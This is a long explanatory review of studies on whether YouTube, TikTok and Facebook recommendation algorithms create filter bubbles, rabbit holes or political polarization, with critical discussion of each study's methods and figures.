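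They also counted recommendations from a list of 4,150 "problematic" channels. The proportion rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth and then declined, perhaps because the list covered fewer of the channels that appeared later. Over the whole trail, 36.1% of accounts encountered at least one listed channel. A low rate can produce a figure that high. If each of 20 recommendations has an independent 2% chance of coming from a listed channel, about a third of viewers will see at least one.

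Being recommended a problematic channel isn't necessarily alarming. The list includes QAnon and white-identity channels, but also "socialist", "religious conservative" and Intellectual Dark Web channels, so a clip from Joe Rogan's podcast would count. These recommendations also didn't depend very strongly on the account's politics. Very-right accounts received 22,146 and centrist accounts 16,101, or about one per account in each group.

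In their 2022 preprint, Haroon and colleagues reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". In the published version, based on the same number of accounts and training videos, they found no meaningful increase in ideological extremity. People who cite the audit as proof of radicalization are probably relying on the preprint. The accounts ran no later than March 2022, when the preprint appeared.

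### What YouTube recommended to real users

*Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* (2022), a Brookings Institution article by Brown and colleagues, describes an audit of YouTube's recommendations to users with real histories rather than invented ones. In autumn 2020, the researchers recruited 527 YouTube users and asked them to install a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. Each participant started from one of 25 assigned videos and followed a fixed rule, such as always clicking on the third recommendation, for 20 steps. The rule prevented participants' own preferences from affecting which recommendations they clicked on.

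Brown and colleagues estimated each video's ideology on a scale from −2 to +2. They looked at which videos people shared in 1,230 political communities on Reddit, then trained a language model to predict the ideology of other videos from their titles, tags and descriptions.

By the end, liberals were seeing slightly more liberal videos than conservatives were, and the range of recommendations had become slightly narrower. The difference was statistically significant but very small, and the two groups' recommendations overlapped a great deal. Recommendations for all groups also drifted modestly to the right, and this drift was far larger than the gap between liberals and conservatives. The researchers couldn't tell whether the algorithm favoured conservative videos or YouTube simply had more of them.

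Only 14 of the 527 participants, about 3%, ended up in what Brown and colleagues call a rabbit hole, meaning that their recommendations were further left or right than 95% of all recommendations in the study and had a variance below 0.4. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.5% to 4.5%. Even 1.5% of YouTube's users would be millions of people. But the participants followed a rule for which videos to click, and a person who prefers extreme videos might get to them much faster.

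Haroon and colleagues also found a lean to the right. The first homepage recommendation for their centrist accounts was a right or very-right video 44% of the time and a centrist video 30% of the time. But Ledwich and Zaitsev reported that the algorithm disadvantaged right-wing channels. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring, because whether a homepage "leans right" depends on where the researchers put the centre, and a centre based on Twitter users may not match one based on hand-labelled channels. The drift that Brown and colleagues found is less vulnerable to this problem, because they compared recommendations at the start and end of the same trails on the same scale.

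### Links to the extremes of both sides

A more recent study suggests that the videos people see from the other side may also be a problem. In *Social Identity Theory and Algorithmic Bias*, Carrasco-Farré, Grimaldi and colleagues (2025) built a network from over 300,000 YouTube videos and 1.7 million recommendation links between them. They were looking for *acrophily*, a preference for the more extreme members of a group.

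The researchers compared the real network with random versions of it to see which kinds of link were more common than chance would predict. Centre-right videos had more links to extreme right-wing videos than expected. Videos at both ends of the spectrum also had more links than expected to extreme videos from the opposing side. If viewers follow these links, left-wing viewers may get to know the right mainly through its most inflammatory voices. This is the opposite of a filter bubble, but it could still make people dislike each other more.

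The business schools that employ two of the researchers have publicized the study in somewhat broader terms. A TBS Education summary (2025) describes a viewer who watches a centre-left video and is guided towards increasingly radical left-wing ones. But the paper's abstract reports a pull towards the extreme of one's own side only for the centre-right, and Esade's *Why algorithms may be making political polarization worse than we think* also gives only the centre-right example.

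Links between two kinds of video can be more common than chance would predict but still rare. If 2% of the links from centre-right videos would lead to the extreme right in a random network and 3% do in the real one, that is 50% more than chance would predict, but 97% of the links still lead elsewhere. Carrasco-Farré and colleagues also claim that the platform's design amplifies these biases rather than just reflecting what users like. A network of links between videos can't establish that, because the same links could appear if many viewers of one video had already sought out the other.

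### TikTok

TikTok mostly chooses the next video itself, so an auditor has no links to follow and must instead signal an account's tastes through what it watches, likes, searches for and follows. *AutoLike* (2025) summarizes a study of real TikTok data, which found that TikTok delivered personalized content 30% to 50% of the time, and that likes and follows had the strongest influence. Half or more of what users saw was therefore not personalized, which should limit how narrow a feed can get.

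The most extensive political audit is *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025). Researchers created hundreds of accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia, and started each one off with Democratic or Republican videos. In 323 experiments between 30 April and 11 November 2024, the accounts watched about 394,000 videos. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more recommendations that matched their own party than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more that matched the opposing party.

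These figures compare the two parties and don't measure how quickly a feed narrows. They also don't show that TikTok intended to help the Republicans. If Republican videos held viewers' attention better that year, an algorithm that ranked only by predicted engagement could have produced the same tilt.

*Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) tracked changes in the feeds of 68 accounts controlled by a language model that could judge what each video was about. The topics included climate change, vaccines and US politics. The results agree with earlier findings that TikTok rapidly moves users on to popular, safe subjects, which would make feeds more alike rather than more extreme. On US politics, however, the feeds gradually drifted towards videos that opposed the account's assigned stance, whereas earlier audits had found a push to the right. The researchers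 suggest that political events in the country may explain this.

TikTok's algorithm, the news and the supply of videos could all have changed between the two audits, so neither reliably shows what the app recommends now. But in both audits, partisan accounts still saw plenty of videos from the other side, especially Democratic accounts in 2024.

All of these studies measure exposure. Even the real users in the study by Brown and colleagues clicked where the researchers told them to, so their clicks don't show what they would have chosen to watch or whether it would have changed their minds. Liu and colleagues tested the effect on opinions with experiments on their own video site. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, tried to separate the algorithm's influence from viewers' own choices, and concluded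 that since 2019 people's viewing has mostly reflected their own preferences.

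## YouTube: separating the algorithm's effect from the user's choice

Suppose a man goes to Amazon for winter gloves, sees a winter hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. Counting clicks attributes that visit to the recommender, but he might have searched for a hat anyway. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) uses this example to explain why estimates based on click counts, which put recommenders' share of a site's activity and revenue at 10% to 30%, probably overstate their effect. The recommender's effect is the difference between what he did and what he would have done without it, but only what he did can be observed.

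A YouTube history full of far-right videos could come from the viewer's own interests, from YouTube's recommendations or from both. Audits can't separate these causes because they record only what YouTube offers, while browsing records show only what people watched.

### Four years of browsing records

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2020) used the desktop browsing records of 309,813 Americans who visited YouTube between January 2016 and December 2019. Most of that period came before YouTube changed its recommender, so the records cover the years that the audits missed.

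The researchers took labels for 974 political channels from the audits by Ribeiro and colleagues and by Ledwich and Zaitsev, and grouped viewers each month by what they mostly watched. The far-right group made up about 0.05% of users and did not grow, but far-right channels' share of all viewing time rose from 0.17% in 2016 to 0.30% in 2019. The share for "anti-woke" channels, which oppose progressive social movements but mostly don't endorse the far right, grew faster, from 0.31% to 1.02%. These shares are small, but about 335,000 Americans watched a video from a far-right channel in an average month.

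Hosseinmardi and colleagues looked for three signs that recommendations were responsible for far-right viewing. The first was people watching more far-right material on YouTube than they sought out elsewhere. The researchers found instead that members of the far-right group were about three times as likely as the average YouTube user to visit far-right news sites. That fits the idea that they brought their tastes with them, although people YouTube had converted might start reading those sites too.

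The second sign was far-right videos getting their viewers mainly from other YouTube videos. The table shows which page people had open just before they watched a video.

| Previous page | Far-right videos | Centrist videos | Mainstream left videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another YouTube video | 35.8% | 32.0% | 40.1% |
| YouTube homepage | 7.9% | 9.4% | 10.7% |
| A user's or channel's page | 6.9% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
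| Search | 6.4% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| A site outside YouTube | 41.3% | 40.2% | 33.7% |

Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress that nearly two-thirds of views of far-right videos came from somewhere other than a previous video, but that figure includes views from the homepage, which YouTube fills with recommendations. If we count the homepage as part of the recommender, recommendations could account for up to about 44% of views of far-right videos, compared with 41% for centrist videos and 51% for mainstream left videos. These figures are somewhat imprecise because some people have several tabs open. The recommender may therefore have brought far-right videos much of their audience, but there is no sign that it favoured them over other political videos.

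The third sign, far-right videos becoming more common as a viewing session went on, did not appear. In sessions of at least 20 videos, they were slightly more common near the beginning, and longer sessions contained a smaller share of them. This is good evidence against recommendations drawing somebody into far-right videos in a single evening. It is weaker evidence against a gradual shift, because 80% of sessions consisted of a single video, and a homepage could change what somebody watches over months without any long session.

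The monthly groups give some evidence about gradual movement. From one month to the next, about 2% of anti-woke viewers moved to the far-right group, while 6% of far-right viewers moved the other way. The anti-woke group was larger, so the numbers of people moving each way were closer to equal than the percentages were. But if a gateway had sent many people to the far right and kept them there, the far-right group should have grown.

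### Subscribers with old resentments

The browsing panel did not record which videos YouTube recommended. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) did, using a browser extension that 1,181 Americans installed in the second half of 2020. The extension saved each YouTube page a participant opened, including the recommendations beside the video and the button showing whether they subscribed to the channel.

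Chen and colleagues combined earlier researchers' lists into one list of 322 "alternative" channels and another of 290 "extremist" ones. The alternative list includes Joe Rogan, who accounted for about a fifth of the time participants spent on that list's channels. The extremist list includes the former Ku Klux Klan leader David Duke. During the study, 15% of participants watched at least one alternative video and 6% watched at least one extremist video.

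In the study, 1.7% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on alternative channels, and 0.6% for 80% of the time spent on extremist ones. This shows that the audience is concentrated, but 0.6% of this sample is about seven people, too few to learn much about what the heaviest viewers are like. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel also produced 85% of the views of extremist videos, and the equivalent figure for alternative channels was 93%.

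Chen and colleagues had 851 participants' answers to a 2018 survey that measured hostile sexism, for example by asking whether women who lose fairly to men usually blame discrimination. Their statistical model predicts that a person with the lowest score would watch alternative channels for 0.4 minutes a week in 2020, and a person with the highest score for 383 minutes. Racial resentment also predicted viewing, but not once the model included hostile sexism. The two scores were so closely correlated (0.84) that the study can't reliably separate them.

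The attitudes came before the viewing, so videos watched in 2020 can't have caused them, though videos watched earlier, such as in 2016, could have. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that YouTube may have introduced some of these people to such channels, and made them more resentful, before they were surveyed.

To count rabbit holes, they applied four conditions one after another.

| Condition added at each step | Share of all video visits | Participants with at least one |
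|---|---|---|
| The participant followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The new video was from a more extreme type of channel than the last | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants met all four conditions and ended up on an extremist channel. The last two conditions are strict, though. If YouTube had introduced someone to an alternative channel in 2018 and they had subscribed, no later recommendation of such channels would qualify. Chen and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound.

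Recommendations depended heavily on what the participant was already watching. When the video was from an alternative channel, 48% of the recommendations beside it were for other alternative channels. Recommendations for alternative or extremist channels were very rare beside mainstream news or the music, gaming and other videos that make up most of YouTube. In 2020, the algorithm therefore did little to bring new viewers to these channels, though it often recommended alternative channels to people already watching them.

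### Bots that begin as copies of a real person

An ideal experiment would give the same person two lives, one in which he chooses his videos and one in which the recommender chooses for him. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) approximated this with automated accounts, which they call counterfactual bots. The main experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers drew sequences of 120 videos from the browsing records of real people between October 2021 and December 2022. They selected 125 sequences, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from viewers of far-right channels, a group that makes up only about 1% of all the sequences.
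2. In the learning phase, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos of a sequence, in the same order, with watching times based on the real person's. YouTube therefore had the same information about all four.
3. In the observation phase, one bot went on to watch the person's next 60 videos. The second always clicked on the top recommendation beside the video, the third picked at random from the top 30 in this sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.
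4. The researchers scored every video by its channel's political leaning and subtracted the score of each rule-following bot from that of the bot that kept copying the person:

$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{person}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

This gap should be negative for right-wing viewers if the recommender pushes them further right than they would go themselves, and positive if their own choices are further right than the recommendations.

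The real person's viewing was more partisan than that of the bots that followed recommendations, and the gap widened as the person's history became more partisan. For centrists, all four bots watched similar videos. For the heaviest viewers of far-right videos, the bots that followed recommendations moved well towards the centre, while the real person's viewing stayed far to the right. Far-left histories gave similar results.

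In a regression, the estimated gap was 0.029 for the top recommendation (95% interval 0.027 to 0.032), 0.016 for a random sidebar choice (0.013 to 0.019) and 0.047 for a random homepage choice (0.045 to 0.050). Video scores have a standard deviation of 0.08, so these gaps are 0.36, 0.20 and 0.59 standard deviations. These estimates are the regression's intercepts. As the researchers write the formula, an intercept is the predicted gap for someone whose first 60 videos included nothing centrist, right-wing or far-right. Few real viewers are like that, but Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the intercepts as evidence of a moderating effect in general. The more useful result is that each extra far-right video in the history added 0.002 to 0.003 to the gap. Twenty extra ones would add 0.04 to 0.06, or half to three-quarters of a standard deviation.

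The gap did not change noticeably over the 60 steps, so the recommendations did not gradually lead the bots to more extreme videos. The recommender did not overreact to bursts of interest either. After users watched several far-right videos in quick succession, their own later choices moved further to the right of the recommendations.

This clever design deals much better than earlier audits did with the objection that bots don't resemble real viewers, but it doesn't quite measure what YouTube's recommender adds to people's viewing. A viewer named Dan might be offered 20 videos in every sidebar, five of them far-right, and always click on one of the five. A bot that clicks at random would pick a far-right video only a quarter of the time. The formula counts the whole of this large gap as Dan's preference, even though he might have watched football if the sidebar had offered him no far-right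 videos.

YouTube was recommending videos to the real users throughout their viewing histories. The experiment therefore compares choosing among recommendations and videos found in other ways with only following recommendations, and shows that following them leads to more moderate viewing. It can't show what these people would have watched without a recommender, or whether earlier recommendations had helped form their tastes.

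### How quickly recommendations follow a change of interest

A second experiment tested whether YouTube keeps recommending far-right videos to people who have lost interest in them. Bots copied 44 heavy viewers of far-right content for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to copying a centrist.

Within about 30 videos, the sidebar had the same average slant as a centrist's, and far-right videos disappeared from it after 30 to 40. The length of the earlier history made almost no difference to the sidebar. The homepage also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it still showed a few far-right videos after 90, and it moderated more slowly for bots with the longer history.

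One viewer might watch 30 videos in a weekend and another in a month. The bots also watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues can't rule out that YouTube would react differently at normal speed. More importantly, the bots changed their habits all at once, whereas a person trying to give up conspiracy videos might still click on one of the few left on the homepage, which could lead YouTube to show more. Even the "long" history of 120 videos is short for someone who has used the same account for ten years.

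Still, the sidebar result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the recommender traps people. In the sidebar, at least, the feedback loop seems to depend on viewers continuing to choose the same kind of video.

### The amplification paradox

Some audits had reported that following recommendations leads to extreme videos, while browsing records suggested that recommendations weren't the main reason people watched them. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation to show how both could be true. (Manoel Horta Ribeiro also led the 2019 audit of radicalization pathways and is an author of the counterfactual-bot study.)

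The simulation has 600 users, ranging from left to right, and 600 items on five topics, from Far Left to Far Right. Centrist items have some appeal for most users, while the 75 Far Right items appeal strongly to a few and hardly at all to the rest. For each user, the recommender finds the ten others with the most similar histories and offers 20 items that they chose. Once all the users have built up histories by choosing according to their tastes, the researchers add new users.

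In the first test, the new users click at random, like an auditor's bot. If they start with one Far Right item, the Far Right share of their recommendations rises from about 13% at first to about 17% by step 20. The two extremes also become more common from every other starting point. Far Right items make up 12.5% of the catalogue, so this increase is modest, but it is in the same direction as the audits had reported. A likely reason is that each random click on a niche item makes the bot look more like the few users who love that niche, so the recommender offers more of what they chose.

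In the second test, the new users are more likely to click on items they value. Users who start in the centre are rarely offered anything extreme and rarely choose it. To decide whether the recommender amplifies a topic, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compare its share of a user's choices with its share of the total value that the user would get from the catalogue:

$$r_{iq} = \frac{\sum_{j \in q} m_{ij}}{\sum_{j} m_{ij}}$$

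where $m_{ij}$ is the value of item $j$ to user $i$, and $q$ is the topic. If Far Right items account for 40% of the total value to somebody, he would choose them 40% of the time when picking from the whole catalogue in proportion to value. If he chooses them only 30% of the time with the recommender, it has *deamplified* them. In the simulation, no group chose extreme items more often than this benchmark, even users who started on the Far Right.

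The model isn't specific to politics. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that Japanese carpentry could show the same pattern, because the pattern depends on a few people loving a topic and most not caring about it. They compare their work to an existence proof because it shows that one simple model, with one reasonable set of numbers, produces both findings. They didn't test how often other settings would do so. Users' tastes never change in the model, so it can't rule out that recommendations create a taste for extreme videos.

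The paradox may also be smaller than it seemed, because Horta Ribeiro and colleagues rely on a 2022 preprint by Haroon and colleagues, and the published version of that preprint no longer reported a meaningful increase in extremity.

### Slanted recommendations on an imitation YouTube

None of these studies measured whether recommendations changed anyone's mind. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a site the researchers built to look like YouTube. Allison Chaney and Brandon Stewart worked on both this study and the 2018 simulation in which recommenders made users more alike.

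The researchers collected real videos about a single policy, along with YouTube's real recommendations for each one, and then changed how many recommendations took each side. Participants answered questions about the policy and returned about a week later to watch a first video. After each video, they chose the next from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. Under the *balanced* algorithm, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the opposite side. Under the *slanted* algorithm, three took the same side and one took the opposite side. Participants then answered the policy questions again. The researchers combined the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

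| | Topic | Participants recruited | Started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | Gun control | 2,583 | June 2021 |
| Study 2 | Minimum wage | 2,442 | April 2022 |
| Study 3 | Minimum wage | 2,826 | April 2022 |
| Study 4 | Minimum wage | 1,032 | May 2024 |

In the first three studies, Liu and colleagues divided participants into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates got a random one. Study 4 tested rabbit holes instead of filter bubbles, with fixed sequences of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. Altogether, the experiments produced over 130,000 manipulated recommendations and 31,000 actions by participants, such as choosing, liking or saving a video.

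The slanted algorithm changed what people watched. Averaged over the first three studies, it raised the liberal share of videos chosen by 6 percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. Participants also mildly preferred their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 points more often than expected by chance.

Among moderates, the slanted algorithm increased viewing time by 7.3 minutes when the first video was liberal (Study 3) and reduced it by 4.9 minutes when the first video was conservative (Study 1). These effects are large relative to the average viewing time of 23 minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their sample leaned somewhat left and disliked a list dominated by conservative videos. If so, one-sided recommendations hold people's attention only when they match the side a person already favours.

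Participants' attitudes hardly changed. In the first three studies, ten of twelve comparisons showed no significant difference between the two algorithms' effects on policy opinions. Both exceptions were in Study 3, where the slanted algorithm made conservatives more conservative by 0.03 on the index, and moderates who had started with a conservative video more conservative by 0.05. Liu and colleagues found no consistent effects on trust in the media or on affective polarization. In Study 4, sequences of increasingly extreme videos had no more effect than sequences of constant extremity.

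The estimates are fairly precise. For conservatives in Study 1, the 95% confidence interval extends to 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step to the right on every five-point question. The researchers calculate that the first three studies could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04.

The two exceptions deserve more attention than the abstract's phrase "limited effects" suggests. They remained significant after correction for the number of tests, were in the direction the filter-bubble theory predicts, and came from the study with the most usable participants. But Study 2, which covered the same policy, didn't reproduce them, so they could still be due to chance or specific to that sample.

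### Has the burden of proof shifted?

In the abstract, Liu and colleagues argue that "the burden of proof for claims about algorithm-induced polarization has shifted." They describe their changes to the recommendations as heavy-handed but short-term. The usual objection is that 23 minutes is too short. They reply that they reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal that published theirs and found a median exposure of only 101 seconds. Many of those experiments still changed people's opinions.

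That reply is weaker than it looks because the treatment was only the difference in the mix of videos, not the length of the session. Both groups watched partisan videos on the same topic. If participants chose at random under the slanted algorithm, their first choice would have a 75% chance of matching the side of the first video, the second 62.5%, the third 56% and the fourth 53%. The chance falls because choosing a video from the other side also switches the slant of the next list. The average chance of a match is about 62%, compared with 50% under the balanced algorithm, a difference of about half a video over four choices. The measured shifts of 6 and 12 points correspond to a quarter of a video for liberals and half a video for conservatives.

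The random first video gives a rough idea of how much opinion change to expect from that. Under the slanted algorithm, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one, and Liu and colleagues report estimates two or three times the smallest algorithm effect they could reliably detect. The two groups differed in the first video they watched and, if they chose at random afterward, in almost one more, for a total of about two. If opinion change is roughly proportional to the number of videos, a difference of a quarter or half of a video should produce between a quarter and three-quarters of the smallest detectable effect. So the experiments would probably have missed the algorithm's effect even if partisan videos persuade people about as well as the first-video results suggest.

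This calculation is crude, because the first video may matter more than later ones and moderates may be easier to persuade than committed partisans. But it suggests that the results mostly show that a 3-to-1 list has little effect on what people choose to watch in one sitting, not that partisan videos don't affect opinions.

The samples were also smaller than the total of nearly 9,000 suggests. The first three studies had 7,851 participants, but only 6,044 remained after the researchers excluded people who took part twice or didn't engage with the videos. They then split these by study, politics and algorithm, and split the moderates again by first video, which left well under 200 moderates per group in Study 1. Study 4 started with only 1,032 people, so its finding that growing extremity makes no difference is the least secure of the four.

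Liu and colleagues acknowledge several other limits of the experiments. The recommendations ignored participants' own viewing histories, and the topics were gun control and the minimum wage, on which many people have already made up their minds. The averages could hide effects on a small group of unusually susceptible viewers, and months or years of exposure could have different effects. The 2023 working paper, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, also lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among its funding. Meta has an obvious interest in the answer, though it doesn't own YouTube. The researchers did register all the experiments in advance, which limits their freedom to pick convenient results.

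Anyone who claims that YouTube's recommendations were turning ordinary viewers into extremists in large numbers now needs new evidence. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the century. But the far-right audience did not grow between 2016 and 2019, and the bots that followed recommendations did not move away from the centre, as both should have if recommendations were radicalizing viewers on that scale.

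These experiments could hardly have detected a slow drift in opinion. Liu and colleagues say they had trouble finding enough suitable participants and may have come close to the limit of what academics can recruit for such time-consuming studies. An experiment with many more people, over months instead of minutes, would probably need a platform's cooperation.

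## Facebook and Instagram: changing the feed during an election

During the 2020 US presidential election, academics and employees of Facebook's parent company, Meta, changed what tens of thousands of consenting users saw in their feeds for three months and surveyed them about politics. Facebook's researchers had already used its records to measure how much news from the opposing political side the ranking removed and how much users skipped on their own.

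### Friends, ranking and clicks

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) analysed the feeds of 10.1 million Americans who had stated a political leaning in their profiles. Over six months, it recorded which stories about politics and other serious news each user's friends shared, which of those appeared in the user's feed, and which the user clicked on. A story was "cross-cutting" if most of the people who shared it had the opposite leaning to the user's.

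| | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of stories from random users | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of stories from friends | 24% | 35% |
| Relative reduction due to ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further relative reduction due to clicks | 6% | 17% |

If 24 of every 100 stories that a liberal's friends shared were cross-cutting, an 8% reduction would leave 22 or 23 of every 100 in her feed. Her mix of friends had a much larger effect on how many she saw.

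Bakshy and colleagues conclude that users' own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than the algorithm did. That was true of conservatives, but for liberals the ranking removed slightly more than their clicks did. The two are also hard to separate, because the ranking took into account which sites a user had clicked on before. (The journal's summary of the paper gives reductions of 15% for ranking and 70% for clicks, which don't match the results in the text.)

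All three researchers worked for Facebook, and they studied only users who stated a political leaning. In *Ideologically diverse news, an agenda for future research* (2015), they report that these users made up only a quarter of active American adults on Facebook, were more likely to be men, and logged in more often than other users. Within the sample, people with weaker leanings tended to see more cross-cutting news, so the figures may overstate how one-sided the average user's feed was.

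*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), by Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues, compared the political news seen by conservatives and liberals among 208 million American users, whose leanings Facebook estimated. The study was part of the 2020 project and covered 640,000 links to political news between September 2020 and January 2021. The researchers used a segregation index based on who else sees the same news. If the audience for the average conservative's news is 70% conservative, and the audience for the average liberal's news is 35% conservative, the index is the difference, 0.35.

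*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that the researchers found about that level of segregation for the news sites people saw in their feeds. Segregation was lower among the people who could have seen a story and higher among those who clicked on, liked or shared it. News from pages and groups had more segregated audiences than news from friends. Far more sites and stories had an almost entirely conservative audience than an almost entirely liberal one.

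Segregation was higher among the people who saw a story than among those who could have seen it. This is what one would expect if the ranking separated the two sides, but differences in when users log in and how far they scroll could also contribute. Isolating the ranking's effect required changing the ranking.

### Three changes to the feed

The US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study brought 17 academics together with Meta's researchers. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports that Meta did not pay the academics and could not block publication. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, and they registered their plans before the data were available. The three feed experiments ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020.

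Participants responded to invitations at the top of their feeds. In the experiment on reshared posts, 1.3% of those who saw the invitation agreed to take part, and the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user. Such heavy use should make any effect of the feed easier to detect. The researchers weighted their main estimates to represent Facebook users more generally.

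#### A chronological feed

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. These users spent much less time on the platforms. (Iyer puts the reduction at 73%, but has probably confused it with the 73% above.) The users also liked, commented and reshared less, and spent some of the freed time on TikTok and YouTube.

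On Facebook, switching to a chronological feed raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and reduced the share of uncivil content by almost half. Untrustworthy sources were those that Meta had repeatedly identified as spreading false information.

#### No reshared posts

In *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess and colleagues also removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. The share of political news in these feeds fell by more than half, and content from untrustworthy sources fell by 30.6%, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. These users spent about 5% less time on Facebook.

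These participants also knew less about recent news, by 0.07 standard deviations. So reshares had informed people as well as misinformed them, although this result is less certain to hold for Facebook users in general.

#### Fewer posts from one's own side

Nyhan and colleagues tested the echo-chamber theory most directly. Facebook estimated each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and scored pages and groups by the average of their followers or members. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. A fishing page with mostly conservative followers would count as conservative even if it never mentioned politics. Nyhan and colleagues argue that posts from such pages can still strengthen a person's political identity.

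The researchers moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed for half of their 23,377 participants. They used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people with almost nothing to read. The average participant in the control group saw 267 posts a day, 143 of them from like-minded sources. The average in the treatment group was 255 posts, 92 of them from like-minded sources. Time on Facebook did not change significantly.

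Participants partly resisted the change. Compared with the control group, they were more likely to react to, comment on or reshare each like-minded post they saw, and slightly less likely to do so with each post from the other side. But they saw more posts from the other side, so they engaged with more of them in total.

| Facebook feed | Share from one's own side | Share from the other side | Own side ÷ other side |
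|---|---|---|---|
| Usual algorithm | 53.7% | 20.7% | 2.6 |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% | 2.6 |
| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% | 1.3 |

The last column suggests that Facebook's algorithm, compared with a chronological feed, favoured sources on both sides over neutral ones but hardly favoured the user's own side over the other. Most of the imbalance must come from the friends, pages and groups people are connected to. But these are shares of all posts, including holiday photos, so they could hide a stronger tilt in political news.

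Few users saw posts only from politically like-minded sources. Nyhan and colleagues also examined the feeds of all active American adults on Facebook, about 231 million, and found that 20.6% got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with opposing political views. Only 6.9% of what the median user saw was about politics.

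### How small an effect the experiments rule out

All three experiments changed users' feeds a lot without measurably changing their political attitudes. Andrew Guess told the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (2023) that ranking and resharing substantially affect what people see on these platforms, but that his team found limited evidence that they affect people's politics off the platforms.

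In a blog post on the results, Cunningham (2023) reports that the 95% margins for affective polarization were about ±0.03 standard deviations in each experiment, and that every estimate was smaller than that. The confidence intervals therefore can't extend much beyond 0.06 standard deviations in either direction, or 1.2 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 20 points.

This is small for one person, but national polarization has also grown slowly. Cunningham cites an increase in American affective polarization of about 1.1 s.d. over 40 years, or roughly 0.03 s.d. per year. The experiments rule out the possibility that a different feed quickly makes partisans like each other, but three months of a different feed could still offset one or two years of that growth.

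The estimates for other attitudes are less precise. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight main outcomes, including ideological extremity, opinions on issues and belief in false claims about the election, and ruled out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more on any of them. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 s.d. of zero. The eighth was an increase of 0.056 s.d. in how consistently people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. This increase wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests, but it was in the opposite direction from what the echo-chamber theory predicts.

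Some groups could also have changed even if the average effect was zero. Nyhan and colleagues looked for differences by ideology, political knowledge, digital literacy and previous exposure to like-minded sources. None of their 272 subgroup estimates was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

#### How much political content did the experiment remove?

The reduction in like-minded posts was large, but most posts weren't about politics. In the control group of the chronological-feed experiment, political content made up 14% of what Facebook users saw. If that share was the same in the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, and the demotion affected political and other posts equally, the number of like-minded political posts in a participant's feed fell from about 20 a day to about 13. Participants could still watch cable news, listen to talk radio and discuss the presidential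 election with their families.

The paper's title calls like-minded sources "not polarizing", which is more than the experiment can show. The experiment tested whether people become less polarized if they see a third fewer posts from such sources for three months, not whether the posts had polarized them in the first place. Someone who has spent ten years in a partisan feed may not change back that quickly.

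Nyhan and colleagues reduced exposure rather than increasing it for ethical reasons, and they warn that an increase might have a larger effect. A later experiment on X found such an asymmetry. Switching the algorithm on changed some political attitudes, but switching it off did not.

Experiments on individual feeds also don't measure the algorithm's effect on what people post, a limitation that *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes in the work of Guess and colleagues.

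### The emergency measures

Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud, although the control groups were supposed to have Facebook's normal algorithm. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that this omission may have misled readers about the chronological-feed experiment.

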